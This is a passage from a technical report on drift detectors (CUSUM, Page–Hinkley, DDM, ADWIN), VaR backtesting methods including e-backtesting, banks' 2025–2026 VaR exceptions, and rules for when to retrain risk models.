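| 5 | 8 | 2,000 | at most 189 |
| 7 | 11 | 15,000 | at most 328 |
| 9.15 | 13 | 125,000 | at most 519 |

Because the test squares the return, a single move of 3.9% is enough to trigger an alarm at a threshold of 5. Normal returns produce such a day about once in 40 years, but fat-tailed returns produce one every nine months. The figures in the last column count only these single-day alarms, so the true intervals between false alarms are shorter. Raising the threshold from 5 to 9.15 makes false alarms about 60 times rarer with normal returns, but with fat-tailed returns it makes single-day alarms less than three times rarer.

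The desk could cap each return at 3% before squaring it. No day could then add more than 2.68 to the sum, so an alarm would need at least two large moves. Detection would be slower, because the sum would rise by only 0.47 a day after the doubling instead of 0.81. The delay may be worth accepting in a month of brief shocks like November 2026.

A bank that runs this test on 500 models with a threshold of 5 should expect a false alarm every four trading days, even with normally distributed returns. To get only one a year across all 500, it needs the threshold of 9.15, which raises the average delay from 8 days to 13. With the fat-tailed returns, the lower threshold would give more than two false alarms a day on average. These would tend to cluster, because one bad market day affects many models at once, and staff would have to deal with them when they were busiest.

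The usual remedy for running many tests at once is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Singh reports that it reduced false alarms but made real shifts harder to detect. However, the detailed results show identical false-alarm counts with and without the correction, so the experiment is weak evidence for the claim. The KS test's reported rate of less than one false alarm in 30 days also looks too low, since fourteen independent tests at the 5% level would give at least one false alarm on about half of all days. Correcting for the number of models also doesn't account for repeated testing over time. E-values are designed for that, because they remain valid measures of evidence however often someone checks them.

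### Page–Hinkley, DDM and ADWIN

Many detectors are designed for forecasts that are either right or wrong. Suppose a model predicts whether a share will rise or fall over the next five minutes and is wrong 40% of the time. After the market changes, it is wrong 50% of the time, no better than a coin toss.

The Page–Hinkley test is a form of CUSUM that accumulates errors above a baseline. With a baseline of 0.40 and a tolerance of 0.01, each wrong forecast adds 0.59 to the sum and each right one subtracts 0.41. After the change, the sum rises by an average of 0.09 per forecast. In *The Blind Spot Paradox*, Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026) estimate the delay by dividing the threshold by this rise. For a threshold of 25, one of the values they tested, the estimated delay is about 280 forecasts, or under four days at 78 forecasts a day.

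DDM, the Drift Detection Method, tracks the error rate p over all n forecasts so far and its standard error, s = √(p(1 − p)/n). It stores the values of p and s from when p + s was lowest. DDM gives a warning when p + s exceeds the stored p by two stored standard errors, and declares drift at three. According to *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation* (2026), the system starts saving data for a possible new model at the warning and replaces the old model when DDM declares drift. After 1,000 forecasts at a 40% error rate, the warning level is 43.1% and the drift level is 44.6%. If the error rate then rose to 50%, DDM would give a warning after about 200 forecasts at the new rate and declare drift after about 510.

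ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent errors and tries many ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the two average error rates differ by more than a threshold ε, it declares drift and discards the older part. The threshold, which *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) traces to a general limit on chance differences called the Hoeffding bound, is:

ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / 2m ), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

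Here n₀ and n₁ are the lengths of the two parts, n is their total, and δ sets how readily the test gives false alarms. With no drift the window keeps growing, so ADWIN can detect smaller and smaller changes. For DDM a long calm period has the opposite effect, because new errors get lost in the all-time average:

| Test | Forecasts until alarm, after 1,000 calm ones | Forecasts until alarm, after 10,000 calm ones |
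|---|---|---|
| Page–Hinkley (threshold 25, fixed baseline) | 280 | 280 |
| DDM (drift level) | 510 | 1,100 |
| ADWIN (δ = 0.002) | 4,200 | 920 |

These figures are based on errors arriving exactly at their average rates. They also aren't directly comparable, because Page–Hinkley at this setting would give a false alarm roughly every 80 trading days, while ADWIN's bound is very conservative.

### Late outcomes and models that correct themselves

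When outcomes arrive late, tests based on prediction errors detect drift later by the same amount. Without a delay, Oda's method detected a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes after 1,300 observations. When each outcome arrived 1,000 observations late, detection took 2,300 observations, and with a lag of 2,000 it took 3,300. The lag did not slow the detection of input shifts. A lender that judges loans after twelve months therefore can't use any test that relies on those outcomes to detect a new pattern of defaults within the first year. It has to use input tests or earlier signs of trouble, such as missed payments.

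An error test can also fail because the model adapts too quickly. Minato and colleagues simulated market returns based on four exchange-traded funds, in which turbulent days tend to cluster, and changed the market's behaviour partway through. Page–Hinkley detected 932 of 1,080 shifts when it monitored a simple decision tree. It detected none when it monitored an adaptive forest, which keeps updating its trees and replacing those that perform badly, because the forest corrected itself before enough errors had accumulated. ADWIN, which compares averages and needs no long build-up of errors, detected 1,063 of the shifts with the same forest. The models made no errors before the shifts, which makes detection easier than in a real market.

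The missed alarms are partly harmless, since the forest had recovered its accuracy. But a bank may want to know that the market has changed, for example because its trading limits are fixed. The desk would have the same problem if it scored returns against its model's latest volatility estimate, because the excess would shrink as the estimate caught up. Scoring them against a fixed 1% avoids this.

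### How the detectors compare

Recent comparisons agree on the trade-off between delay and false alarms but not on the best detector. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, tested ten detectors at their default settings on 16 streams of data, some simulated and some from an insect-classification benchmark. ADWIN and CUSUM were among the fastest. Page–Hinkley and DDM were slower and gave fewer false alarms. On one simulated stream with gradual drift, Iovine and colleagues also varied the model that the detectors monitored:

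| Model monitored | Detector | Observations to detect | Drifts missed | Observations between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | ADWIN | 518 | 40% | 9,728 |
| Naive Bayes | CUSUM | 2,858 | 60% | 91,195 |
| Naive Bayes | DDM | 2,689 | 70% | 238,456 |
| Decision tree | ADWIN | 603 | 20% | 6,846 |
| Decision tree | CUSUM | 975 | 40% | 70,801 |
| Decision tree | DDM | 711 | 40% | 1,408 |

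DDM gave the fewest false alarms with one model and the most with the other, so a bank has to measure the false-alarm rate on its own model rather than rely on a published one.

Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, inserted artificial changes into seven real datasets, including electricity and weather data. They ran 50 trials for each dataset and type of change and tuned each of 14 detectors on the other datasets. SEED and STEPD, which compare recent errors with earlier ones, were the most consistent. Page–Hinkley was among the worst in almost every setting, even after tuning, although it scored competitively overall in Iovine and colleagues' tests. The two studies differ in data, settings and scoring, so the reason for the discrepancy is unclear. The ranking by Cerqueira and colleagues is a weaker guide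 for a trading firm because they shuffled the data before inserting each change, which removes the runs of turbulent days that make false alarms common in markets, and because they assumed that every outcome is known immediately.

There is little evidence from financial data. Minato and colleagues also tested several combinations of detector and model on a bank-account fraud benchmark. The models' error rates hardly changed at the shifts marked in the data, and no combination scored above 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. A test that tracks the error rate can't detect a shift that doesn't raise it, and arguably it shouldn't.

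Forecasts of a quantity, such as a price or volatility, pose another difficulty because they miss by varying amounts instead of being simply right or wrong. In *AdaptLSTM* (2026), an experiment on forecasting cloud computing load, ADWIN and DDM raised no alarms in any of four drift scenarios, while Page–Hinkley raised one in each.

*Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting* (Kwak, Jung and Park, 2027) tested drift detectors on real daily exchange rates for eight currencies. A simple linear model forecast the next 96 days, and each alarm triggered retraining. ADWIN triggered one retraining, which reduced the mean squared error by 5% compared with never retraining. KSWIN, which applies the KS test to recent errors, triggered 13 and reduced the error by 12%. Retraining on a fixed schedule matched KSWIN's 12% reduction with only seven updates.

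## How do banks decide from losses that a risk model has failed?

Banks count exceptions, the days when their losses exceed the VaR forecast. Under the traffic-light test, which the Basel Committee introduced in 1996, a bank with too many exceptions in 250 trading days must hold more capital. The test is easy to run, but a 99% VaR produces only two or three exceptions in a normal year, so the test can take a long time to detect a bad model and sometimes rejects a good one. A newer method, e-backtesting, lets a bank re-examine the same exceptions every day without increasing the chance of a false alarm. It would take about half as long to detect the trading desk's doubled volatility.

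### The traffic-light test

Each day the bank compares its trading result with the 99% VaR it forecast the evening before, and counts an exception if it lost more than that. Up to four exceptions in the latest 250 days put the bank in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone and ten or more in the red zone. Large US banks still follow the older version of the rules, in which the capital charge is normally the average ten-day VaR times a multiplier that starts at 3 and rises with the number of exceptions. The Basel Committee's newer rules base capital on expected shortfall, with a multiplier that starts at 1.5, but they still count exceptions against VaR.

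The last two columns give the chance of at least that many exceptions in 250 days, for a correct model and for one whose VaR is exceeded on 2% of days. Both are calculated on the assumption that exceptions are independent.

| Exceptions | Zone | Multiplier, older rules | Multiplier, newer rules | Correct model (1%) | Flawed model (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 3.00 | 1.50 | – | – |
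| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 1.70 | 10.8% | 56% |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 1.76 | 4.1% | 38% |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.83 | 1.4% | 24% |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 1.88 | 0.4% | 13% |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 1.92 | 0.1% | 7% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.03% | 3% |

The multipliers follow from the normal distribution. Five exceptions in 250 days is a rate of 2%, and under a normal distribution losses exceed 2.05 times the volatility on 2% of days. A 99% VaR should be 2.33 times the volatility, so the forecasts were too low by a factor of about 1.13. Multiplying the base multiplier of 3 by 1.13 gives 3.4.

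The multiplier stops at 4, however, which is too low for this desk. Its ten-day VaR at 1% volatility is about $7.4 million (the daily figure times the square root of ten), which gives a capital charge of $22 million. The charge rises to $29 million in the red zone, but at 2% volatility it should be $44 million, so the maximum penalty covers only a third of the shortfall. The bank still has to repair the model, and in the red zone it may lose permission to use it.

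### How often the count misleads

A correct model reaches the yellow zone in about 11% of years and the red zone in about one year in 4,000. The test misses faulty models much more often. A model whose true exception rate is 2%, which corresponds to a true volatility of 1.13% when the model assumes 1%, stays green in 44% of years. Lowering the threshold to four exceptions would catch more such models, but it would also penalise a correct one in about a quarter of years.

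When volatility doubles, the exception rate jumps to 12% and the model is certain to fail the test, but not immediately. If the desk doesn't adjust the model, the fifth exception comes after 41 trading days on average, and after more than 60 in about one case in eight. If the window already holds two exceptions from calmer months, the average wait is 25 days. Banks then update the multiplier only once a quarter, which can add a further delay of up to three months.

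A 500-day historical simulation would need roughly 50 days to reach five exceptions, because it adjusts slightly as new returns enter its window. The exponentially weighted average would typically have one or two exceptions in the first 60 days and would probably stay in the green zone. CUSUM, which uses the size of every return, would signal a change after only about eight days.

### Kupiec's and Christoffersen's tests

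The traffic-light test penalises only forecasts that are too low. In 1995 the economist Paul Kupiec proposed a test that also looks for forecasts that are too high. For x exceptions in n days, it compares how well the observed rate and the promised 1% explain the data:

LR = 2 · ln [ (1 − x/n)ⁿ⁻ˣ · (x/n)ˣ / (0.99ⁿ⁻ˣ · 0.01ˣ) ]

At the 5% significance level, the test rejects the model when LR exceeds 3.84. Over 250 days, that happens with seven or more exceptions, or with none. A correct model has no exceptions in 8% of years, so the test's real false-alarm rate is 9.5%, not 5%. The 3.84 threshold is accurate only for large samples, and 250 days is too few for such rare events.

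Peter Christoffersen added a test in 1998 for exceptions that come in clusters. Suppose the desk has four exceptions in a year, two of them on consecutive days. An exception came the day after one of the four exceptions (25%), but after only 3 of the 245 quiet days (1.2%). The likelihood ratio is 4.1, so Christoffersen's test rejects a model that the traffic-light test puts in the green zone. The test is useful because the models Pritsker criticised, whose VaR is right on average but too low in turbulent weeks, would be expected to produce clusters. But the evidence here is thin because it depends on one pair of days. If those two exceptions had been two days apart, the test would not have rejected the model.

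### The exceptions of 2025 and 2026

Goldman Sachs had two exceptions in the second quarter of 2025, none in the third and one in the fourth, according to Risk.net's *Goldman tripped up by VAR in Q4*. BNY and Citizens also had exceptions in the fourth quarter. Risk.net reported in *Wall Street giants rack up VAR breaches* that Goldman had three more in the first quarter of 2026, the most of any major US bank, and that its multiplier rose above three for the first time in over a decade. JP Morgan and Bank of America reported two, and Morgan Stanley's losses also exceeded its forecasts.

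Goldman's six exceptions all fall within about 250 trading days, which corresponds to a multiplier of 3.5 unless supervisors agreed to disregard some of them. A correct model would have six or more exceptions in 4% of years. Kupiec's test gives a statistic of 3.56, just below the threshold for rejecting the model. The probability of three exceptions in a single quarter is about 2%, but one such result would not be surprising across several large banks and several quarters.

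Goldman Sachs' *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the second quarter reports a lower count, with one exception in the first half of 2026 and none in the first half of 2025. The confidence level can't explain this, because the filing uses a 95% VaR, which is lower than a 99% VaR and should therefore produce about five times as many exceptions. An earlier Risk.net article, *Goldman breached VAR limit 16 times in H1*, notes that the bank's internal limit measure differs from the regulatory one.

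The main reason is probably what the bank counts as a loss. US capital rules require banks to leave out fees, commissions and intraday trading, but Goldman's quarterly report uses daily net revenues, which include intraday trading and the spread between its buying and selling prices. If overnight positions lose $150 million and client business earns $100 million the next day, the published count is based on a loss of only $50 million.

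Client business earned a great deal in this period. Goldman Sachs's net revenue from these positions exceeded $100 million on 77 of the 123 trading days in the first half and was negative on only seven. A correct 95% VaR should have produced about six exceptions, and the probability of one or none was just over 1%. Client revenue can hide losses that the model failed to predict, so the published count is of little use for judging the model. Goldman expects fewer exceptions when most days are profitable. The regulatory count is the better guide because it excludes much of this revenue.

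US banks' exceptions more than doubled in the volatile third quarter of 2026, and multipliers rose for Bank of America and Goldman, according to a headline listed with Risk.net's *Goldman VAR dips on equities and rates risk*. Goldman's two exceptions from spring 2025 had left the window by then, leaving four. That is too few to raise the multiplier above the minimum, so Goldman must have had at least one new exception after March.

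### Betting against the model every day

A bank that uses the traffic-light test once a year has a 68% chance of at least one false yellow result in ten years, even if its model is always correct. Checking more often raises that chance, and a risk manager can hardly avoid looking at losses every day. Dimitriadis and Hoga (2026), in *Systemic Risk Surveillance*, point out that a bank that keeps repeating a test designed for one use is almost certain to reject a correct model eventually.

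E-backtesting solves this with an e-value, a test statistic that is never negative and averages at most one if the hypothesis is true (Ramdas and Wang, 2025, *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*). The hypothesis here is that the VaR forecasts are high enough. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (Grob, Daniele and Ziegel, 2026) describes an e-value as a bet with one unit of money against the hypothesis.

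Suppose the risk manager starts with an imaginary $1 and each day stakes a fraction λ of the current capital on an exception. If the model is correct, an exception has a probability of 1%, so fair odds return 100 times the stake. The update rule is:

new capital = old capital × (1 − λ + λ · I / 0.01)

The indicator I is 1 on a day with an exception and 0 otherwise. With λ = 0.05, a day without an exception multiplies the capital by 0.95, and a day with one multiplies it by 5.95. If the model is correct, the average factor is 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 5.95 = 1, so the bet breaks even on average.

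The manager rejects the model once the capital reaches $20. Someone who always stopped at that point would collect $20 each time. If the capital reached $20 more than 5% of the time under a correct model, the average payout would exceed the starting stake of $20 × 0.05 = $1, which is impossible in a fair game. This result is called Ville's inequality. *On E-Backtesting* (Oestmann and Dickhaus, 2026) uses it to derive a rejection threshold of 1/α for a false-alarm probability of α. The 5% limit covers the whole life of the bet, however often the manager checks the capital.

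With a 5% stake, two exceptions within 13 trading days or three within 48 are enough to bring the capital to $20. When the desk's volatility doubles, the capital passes $20 within 17 days in half of all cases and takes 21 days on average. The traffic-light test needs 41 days, about twice as long, and has a looser limit on false alarms.

Those figures assume that the bet starts on the day volatility doubles. In practice the bank won't know when to start, and a bet placed during a calm year loses money:

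| Daily stake | Average days to reach $20, starting from $1 | Capital after a calm year with two exceptions | Average days to reach $20 from there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 43 | $0.33 | about 60 |
| 5% | 21 | $0.0001 | about 75 |

The larger stake is therefore faster only if the bet started recently. A bank could go back to $1 every quarter, but each new bet would carry its own 5% risk of a false alarm. It could also vary the stake, as long as it sets each day's stake before seeing that day's loss. In *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models*, Wang and Yu (2026) choose stakes that would have made the capital grow fastest on past data, and cap them at the exception probability, which is 1% for a 99% VaR.

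The guarantee holds only if the bank chooses the bet's start date without knowing the losses. For Goldman, a 5% bet started on the first trading day of January 2026 would have stood at about $11 at the end of March, after three exceptions in 61 days. It would have passed $20 earlier in the quarter if the third exception came within the first 48 days. But a January start looks attractive only in hindsight. The same bet started in April 2025 would have been worth about $0.16 by the end of March 2026, despite six exceptions.

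Critics of e-values are right that they are cautious. A test based on e-values must stay valid however long monitoring continues, so it needs more evidence than a test with a fixed end date. Dimitriadis and Hoga therefore set the monitoring period in advance. If the model is correct, exceptions are independent events with a known probability. Dimitriadis and Hoga can therefore simulate the whole period many times and choose a threshold that gives almost exactly the intended probability of a false alarm. This makes the test more sensitive, but the bank can no longer run it indefinitely.

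They applied this to CoVaR, a measure of how much a bank could lose when the wider market is in distress. With both probabilities set at 5%, market distress and a bank loss above CoVaR occur together on only 1 day in 400, so the usual large-sample formulas would be unreliable. On data for large US banks covering the financial crisis, the pandemic and the 2025 tariff turmoil, their test rejected a model that held correlations constant but not one that let them vary.

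Continuous monitoring can also reveal errors that cancel out over a long sample. Grob and colleagues tested inflation forecasts for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland, and found that calibration failed in distinct episodes, such as the euro area's inflation surge after the pandemic. Tests on the whole sample often missed these episodes. Both studies used models the researchers had fitted to public data, so they are weaker evidence about the forecasts banks report.

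### Why expected shortfall is harder to test

Banks can test a VaR forecast by checking whether each loss exceeds it, because the probability of exceeding a correct forecast is known. Wang and Yu note that counting losses above an expected-shortfall forecast does not work as a test, because expected shortfall also depends on the size of the losses beyond VaR, which a count ignores.

The standard e-value for expected shortfall uses the VaR forecast as well. When the loss exceeds VaR, its value is:

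e = (loss − VaR) / (0.025 × (expected shortfall − VaR))

On other days it is zero, and it replaces the term I / 0.01 in the betting rule. At 1% volatility, the desk's 97.5% VaR is $1.96 million and its expected shortfall is $2.34 million. With a stake of 2.5%, a loss of $2.5 million multiplies the capital by 2.4 and a loss of $4 million multiplies it by 6.4. After the desk's volatility doubles, this bet reaches $20 in roughly 20 days, about as fast as the VaR bet does with twice the stake.

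The formula needs the true VaR, which a bank can only estimate. Wang and Yu show that if the estimate is even slightly wrong, the average factor can exceed one even when the expected-shortfall forecast is correct, and the test then loses its protection against false alarms. They propose running the bet for every plausible VaR at once and rejecting the forecast only if the smallest resulting capital passes the threshold. The bank then doesn't need a VaR forecast, but it has to assume a standard model of how volatility changes from day to day, and taking the smallest capital delays detection.

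Scarce data is a further obstacle. Oestmann and Dickhaus ask how many days a test needs to detect that a bank has VaR right but understates the gap between VaR and expected shortfall. Only 2.5% of days, or about six a year, provide evidence of this. If the true gap is twice the reported one and losses beyond VaR follow an exponential distribution, even the best constant stake would need about four years to reach $20. It makes sense that supervisors set capital by expected shortfall but still test the model by counting VaR exceptions.

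### A rare event or a bad model?

A bank with too many exceptions can argue, sometimes correctly, that its model was sound and the market moves were extraordinary. Goldman Sachs says that VaR works best when there are "no sudden fundamental changes or shifts in market conditions". But a bank that makes this argument is also admitting that its model is weakest during sudden market changes, when the bank needs it most.

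Under the Basel Committee's guidance, a supervisor's response to an exception depends on its cause. If the bank recorded its positions wrongly or the model measured risk too crudely, the higher multiplier should apply. If the cause was bad luck or a market move that no reasonable model would have anticipated, the supervisor has more discretion. After a lasting change in market conditions, the guidance suggests that the bank build the new conditions into its model as quickly as it safely can. US rules also allow a supervisor to set a different multiplier from the one that the number of exceptions would normally require. In June 2020 the European Union let supervisors disregard pandemic exceptions that didn't result from faults in the model.

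That last condition is hard to apply. A model that takes a year to reflect a doubling of volatility is faulty, but the fault shows up only when volatility doubles, so the bank can blame every exception on the market. Exceptions at competitors in the same quarter are weak evidence for the bank's explanation, because they could result from a shared shock or from a shared reliance on the same recent price history.

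Exceptions in the weeks after a shock are better evidence. After a single shock in an otherwise unchanged market, the desk has an 82% chance of no exceptions in the next 20 trading days. If volatility has doubled and the model hasn't adjusted, the chance is 7%. A supervisor could therefore wait a month and apply the higher multiplier if exceptions continue. By this standard, the US banks' case was weaker after the third quarter of 2026 than after the first, although a second, unrelated shock could also explain the new exceptions.

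## When should a model be retrained?

A bank should retrain a model when the loss it expects to avoid is larger than the cost of retraining. Both are hard to measure, so many firms use simpler rules. They retrain on fixed dates, when a drift test raises an alarm, or when they forecast that the model will soon get worse. Retraining on fixed dates does surprisingly well in experiments, though few of those experiments used market data. After a sudden change, the bank must also choose which data to train on. Ten days of new returns are too few for a precise estimate, and the older returns reflect different market conditions.

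### Comparing the costs

Let p be the probability that the market has really changed. If it has, keeping the stale model costs L. Retraining costs C whether or not the market has changed, and it removes a share r of the loss. The expected costs are:

keep the model: pL

retrain: C + p(1 − r)L

Retraining is cheaper when C is less than prL, so the bank should retrain when:

p > C / (rL)

With L = 100, C = 20 and r = 1, the threshold is 20%. If retraining removes half of the loss (r = 0.5), the threshold rises to 40%. If r is 0.2 or less, retraining is not worthwhile even when the change is certain.

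For the trading desk, the probability that volatility has just doubled is about 9% after one 3% loss and 83% after a second the next day. Under either threshold, the bank would keep the model after one such loss and retrain after two. Halving or doubling C or L moves the 20% threshold to 10% or 40%, which doesn't change the decision, so rough estimates of the costs are enough.

*Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Katz, 2026) reaches the same rule, with r = 1, from a different starting point. An ideal Bayesian model would update after every observation and never become stale, while a deployed model stays as it was when last trained. Katz calls the gap between the two "learning debt" and treats retraining as a way to reduce it. In one example, retraining costs about $1,000 and a stale model costs $500 a day. If a shift is certain, retraining is worthwhile when the model would otherwise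 stay stale for more than two days. If the probability of a shift is 50%, the break-even point is four days.

Katz also suggests assuming a higher probability of change around known events. The bank might normally expect volatility to double once in 500 days but put the chance at 1 in 50 on the day of a major policy announcement. A single 3% loss that day would then raise p to 50%, enough to justify retraining. The article is conceptual and does not test the idea on data.

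The formula compares retraining today with never retraining, but a bank can also wait. Suppose the loss of 100 builds up at 5 a day over 20 days, p is 30%, and tomorrow's returns will settle whether the market has changed. Retraining today costs 20. Waiting a day costs nothing if the market hasn't changed and 25 if it has (5 for the day's loss and 20 for retraining), so its expected cost is 7.5. Retraining today is cheaper than waiting only if p is above 80%. Evidence seldom arrives that fast, even on a trading desk. A lender that waits a year for defaults learns almost nothing from one more day, so the simple threshold suits it better.

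### Fixed dates

Retraining on a fixed schedule requires choosing an interval, but no drift test or estimate of p. The choice of interval often makes little difference. *Volatility forecasting with machine learning and intraday commonality* (2022) reports nearly identical errors for a volatility model refitted weekly, monthly or yearly. For one-day forecasts, the mean squared errors were 0.267, 0.267 and 0.269, respectively. The model takes recent volatility as an input, so it can respond to a jump without refitting. *Regression Based Expected Shortfall Backtesting* (2018) tested forecasts for 200 stocks between 2010 and 2019. Refitting at least quarterly on four or more years of data kept the share of rejected forecasts below 11%, but the test period contained no shock on the scale of 2008 or 2020.

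Results outside finance are similar. *ML-Based Bidding Price Prediction for Pay-As-Bid Ancillary Services Markets* (2025) found that switching between weekly and monthly retraining hardly changed revenue in German auctions for reserve electricity. Models that forecast a range of outcomes, as a VaR model does, may need more frequent updates. *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) found that, on one set of retail sales data, the best interval was three to four weeks for single-number forecasts but about two weeks for probabilistic ones.

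*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared retraining on a calendar schedule with two alarm rules when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. One rule retrained the model when the recent error rate passed a threshold, and the other when the drift detector ADWIN raised an alarm. Most of the 3,933 runs had a limit of 5, 10 or 20 retrainings. The data were artificial streams, network traffic and LendingClub consumer loans, so only the loan results are financial. The table shows accuracy after the change, with the loan columns averaged over abrupt, gradual and recurring changes.

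| Rule | Artificial data, abrupt change, frozen model | Loans, frozen model | Loans, model updated after every outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dates | 70.3% | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 66.7% | 71.3% |
| ADWIN alarm | 61.4% | 69.2% | 70.4% |
| No retraining | 48.9% | 48.9% | 71.5% |

With frozen models, fixed dates did better than the alarm rules largely because the alarm rules used their limited retrainings badly. When new models could take effect quickly, the error-threshold rule used an average of 11.7 retrainings on noise before the change and had none left afterwards. ADWIN often left much of its allowance unused. The result therefore depends partly on the limit on retraining. A bank that can retrain as often as it likes wastes money on a false alarm but can still retrain when a real change comes.

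The loan results are also less certain than those from artificial data, because Dasari had only three pairings of loan years and added artificial changes to the data. The 1.2-point gap between the calendar and ADWIN could easily be due to chance. When conditions in the artificial data switched back and forth, the error threshold did better than the calendar (60.1% against 56.0%), but that difference wasn't statistically significant either.

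The last column of the table matters more than the choice of rule, because retraining added nothing when the model adjusted slightly after every outcome. The desk's exponentially weighted average works this way, so a bank that uses it has little need for a retraining trigger. Katz makes a similar point about trading systems that update almost continuously, where the question becomes how much to learn from each observation. But Dasari assumed that every outcome arrives immediately. A lender that learns of defaults a year late can't keep its model current this way.

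Slow deployment can make retraining less frequent than scheduled. In Dasari's slowest core setting, retraining was scheduled every 500 observations, but a new model took 520 to take effect. Since one retraining had to finish before the next could start, every other scheduled retraining was skipped. Similarly, a bank that schedules monthly retraining but needs five weeks to train and install each model will retrain only every two months.

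### Alarms from drift tests

Retraining only after an alarm saves work, but the model may be less accurate. *Prepared for the Unknown* (Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with monthly retraining at the Dutch bank ING. The models forecast how busy the bank's servers would be, so the data weren't financial. They were 16 series of processor and memory use covering about nine months of 2023. The drift test monitored these series rather than the forecast errors, and the researchers retrained the models at the end of any week in which it raised an alarm.

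Retraining in response to alarms required 50% to 67% fewer retrainings. Forecasts were worse for eight series, better for seven and unchanged for one. The average loss of accuracy was under 1%, but the error rose by 19% for one machine's memory use. That machine's load had short, sudden changes. The detector stopped monitoring after each alarm while it collected a new reference sample, and it missed a large change during that time. The first retraining also came before there was enough new data to learn from. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues suggest using fixed dates for series like this one and alarms for the rest.

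*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) compares annual retraining with a rule triggered by drift. Over nine yearly periods, annual retraining cost 45 units and the drift rule cost 12. (The paper attributes the 12 to one retraining and two recalibrations, but at its stated costs of 5 units per retraining and 1 per recalibration, those would total only 7.) Annual retraining gave an AUC of 0.661, against 0.641 for the drift rule. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Whether the extra 0.02 is worth 33 units depends on the cost of the model's mistakes, which a drift test doesn't measure.

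### Forecasts of the model's performance

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, include that cost directly. They look for the retraining schedule that minimises:

total cost = α × (number of retrainings) + (sum of the error rates in each period)

Here α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. If α is 0.5, retraining once costs as much as getting half of a period's predictions wrong.

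Regol and colleagues start with a small collection of past models, each scored on later data. They fit a simple regression that predicts a model's error rate from when it was trained, when it was used, the time between the two and how far the data had shifted. They use it to forecast the errors of the current model and of models that haven't been trained yet. They then estimate a range of total costs for retraining now and another for keeping the current model, and retrain if the 95th percentile is lower for retraining.

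They tested this on five real datasets and two artificial ones, none of them from financial markets. The closest was a task of predicting whether electricity prices in New South Wales would rise or fall:

| Rule | Retrainings when cheap (α = 0.1) | Total cost | Retrainings when expensive (α = 0.9) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN alarm | 1.0 | 2.47 | 1.0 | 3.27 |
| Fixed interval | 1.0 | 2.54 | 1.0 | 3.34 |
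| CARA, an earlier cost-based method | 0.3 | 2.73 | 0 | 2.78 |
| Performance forecast | 2.5 | 2.24 | 0.1 | 2.69 |
| Perfect foresight | 5.6 | 1.93 | 0 | 2.68 |

ADWIN retrained equally often at both retraining costs because its trigger doesn't depend on cost. Across a range of α values, the performance forecast had the lowest total cost on six of the seven datasets, and CARA's was slightly lower on the seventh, flight delays. But when the retraining cost was low, the performance forecast retrained less than half as often as was optimal.

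Regol and colleagues also prove that the best schedule has at most T − √(α/L) retrainings, where T is the number of periods and L is now the most the error rate can change when the training data is one period newer. With eight periods, α = 0.5 and L = 0.01, the limit is 0.93, so the best schedule has no retrainings.

The method assumes that past declines in accuracy help predict future ones, which seems doubtful for a market shock. When Kwak and colleagues adapted the method to daily exchange rates, it never triggered retraining with a simple linear forecasting model, so the error was the same as with no retraining.

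Kwak and colleagues' method, PILOT, learns when to retrain a model from its forecast errors. Using past data, they calculate how much a frozen model's average error rose from one short period to the next. They then train a small neural network to predict these rises from the recent pattern of errors. In live use, the system retrains the model when the network's output is more than one standard deviation above its usual level.

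Across eight datasets, PILOT had the best average rank with each of three forecasting models. Its results varied widely on exchange rates, the only financial data. With the linear model, PILOT reduced the mean squared error by 13% compared with no retraining, the best result of any rule, but it retrained 23 times and was only slightly more accurate than retraining on a fixed schedule. With iTransformer, a larger neural network, PILOT increased the error by 20% and ranked last. The trigger also reacts slowly, because the system can't score a 96-day forecast until all 96 days have passed.

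A learned trigger can still help when outcomes arrive late. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) describes a trigger that learns from the results of its earlier decisions. When outcomes were delayed, this trigger did better than a fixed schedule with the same number of retrainings.

### Which data to train on after a shock

Just after volatility doubles, the desk has only a few daily returns from the more volatile period. If returns are normal with a mean of zero, the standard error of a volatility estimate from n days is roughly the volatility divided by √(2n). The table compares an estimate that uses only the days since volatility doubled with one that always uses the latest 250 days.

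| Days since the break | Standard error, new days only | 95% range for estimated volatility (true value 2%) | Corresponding 99% VaR | Average estimate from the latest 250 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% of volatility | 1.1% to 2.9% | $2.7m to $6.7m | 1.06% |
| 60 | 9% | 1.6% to 2.4% | $3.8m to $5.5m | 1.31% |
| 250 | 4.5% | 1.8% to 2.2% | $4.2m to $5.1m | 2.00% |

After ten days, a VaR estimated from the new data alone could plausibly be anywhere from $2.7 million to $6.7 million, when the correct figure is $4.65 million. If returns have fat tails, as in a Student t distribution with six degrees of freedom, the standard errors are about 1.6 times as large. But the 250-day estimate is 47% too low, so the ten-day estimate is still the better guide. If volatility had risen only to 1.3%, both estimates would typically be off by about 22%. The case for discarding old data is therefore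 stronger when the break is larger.

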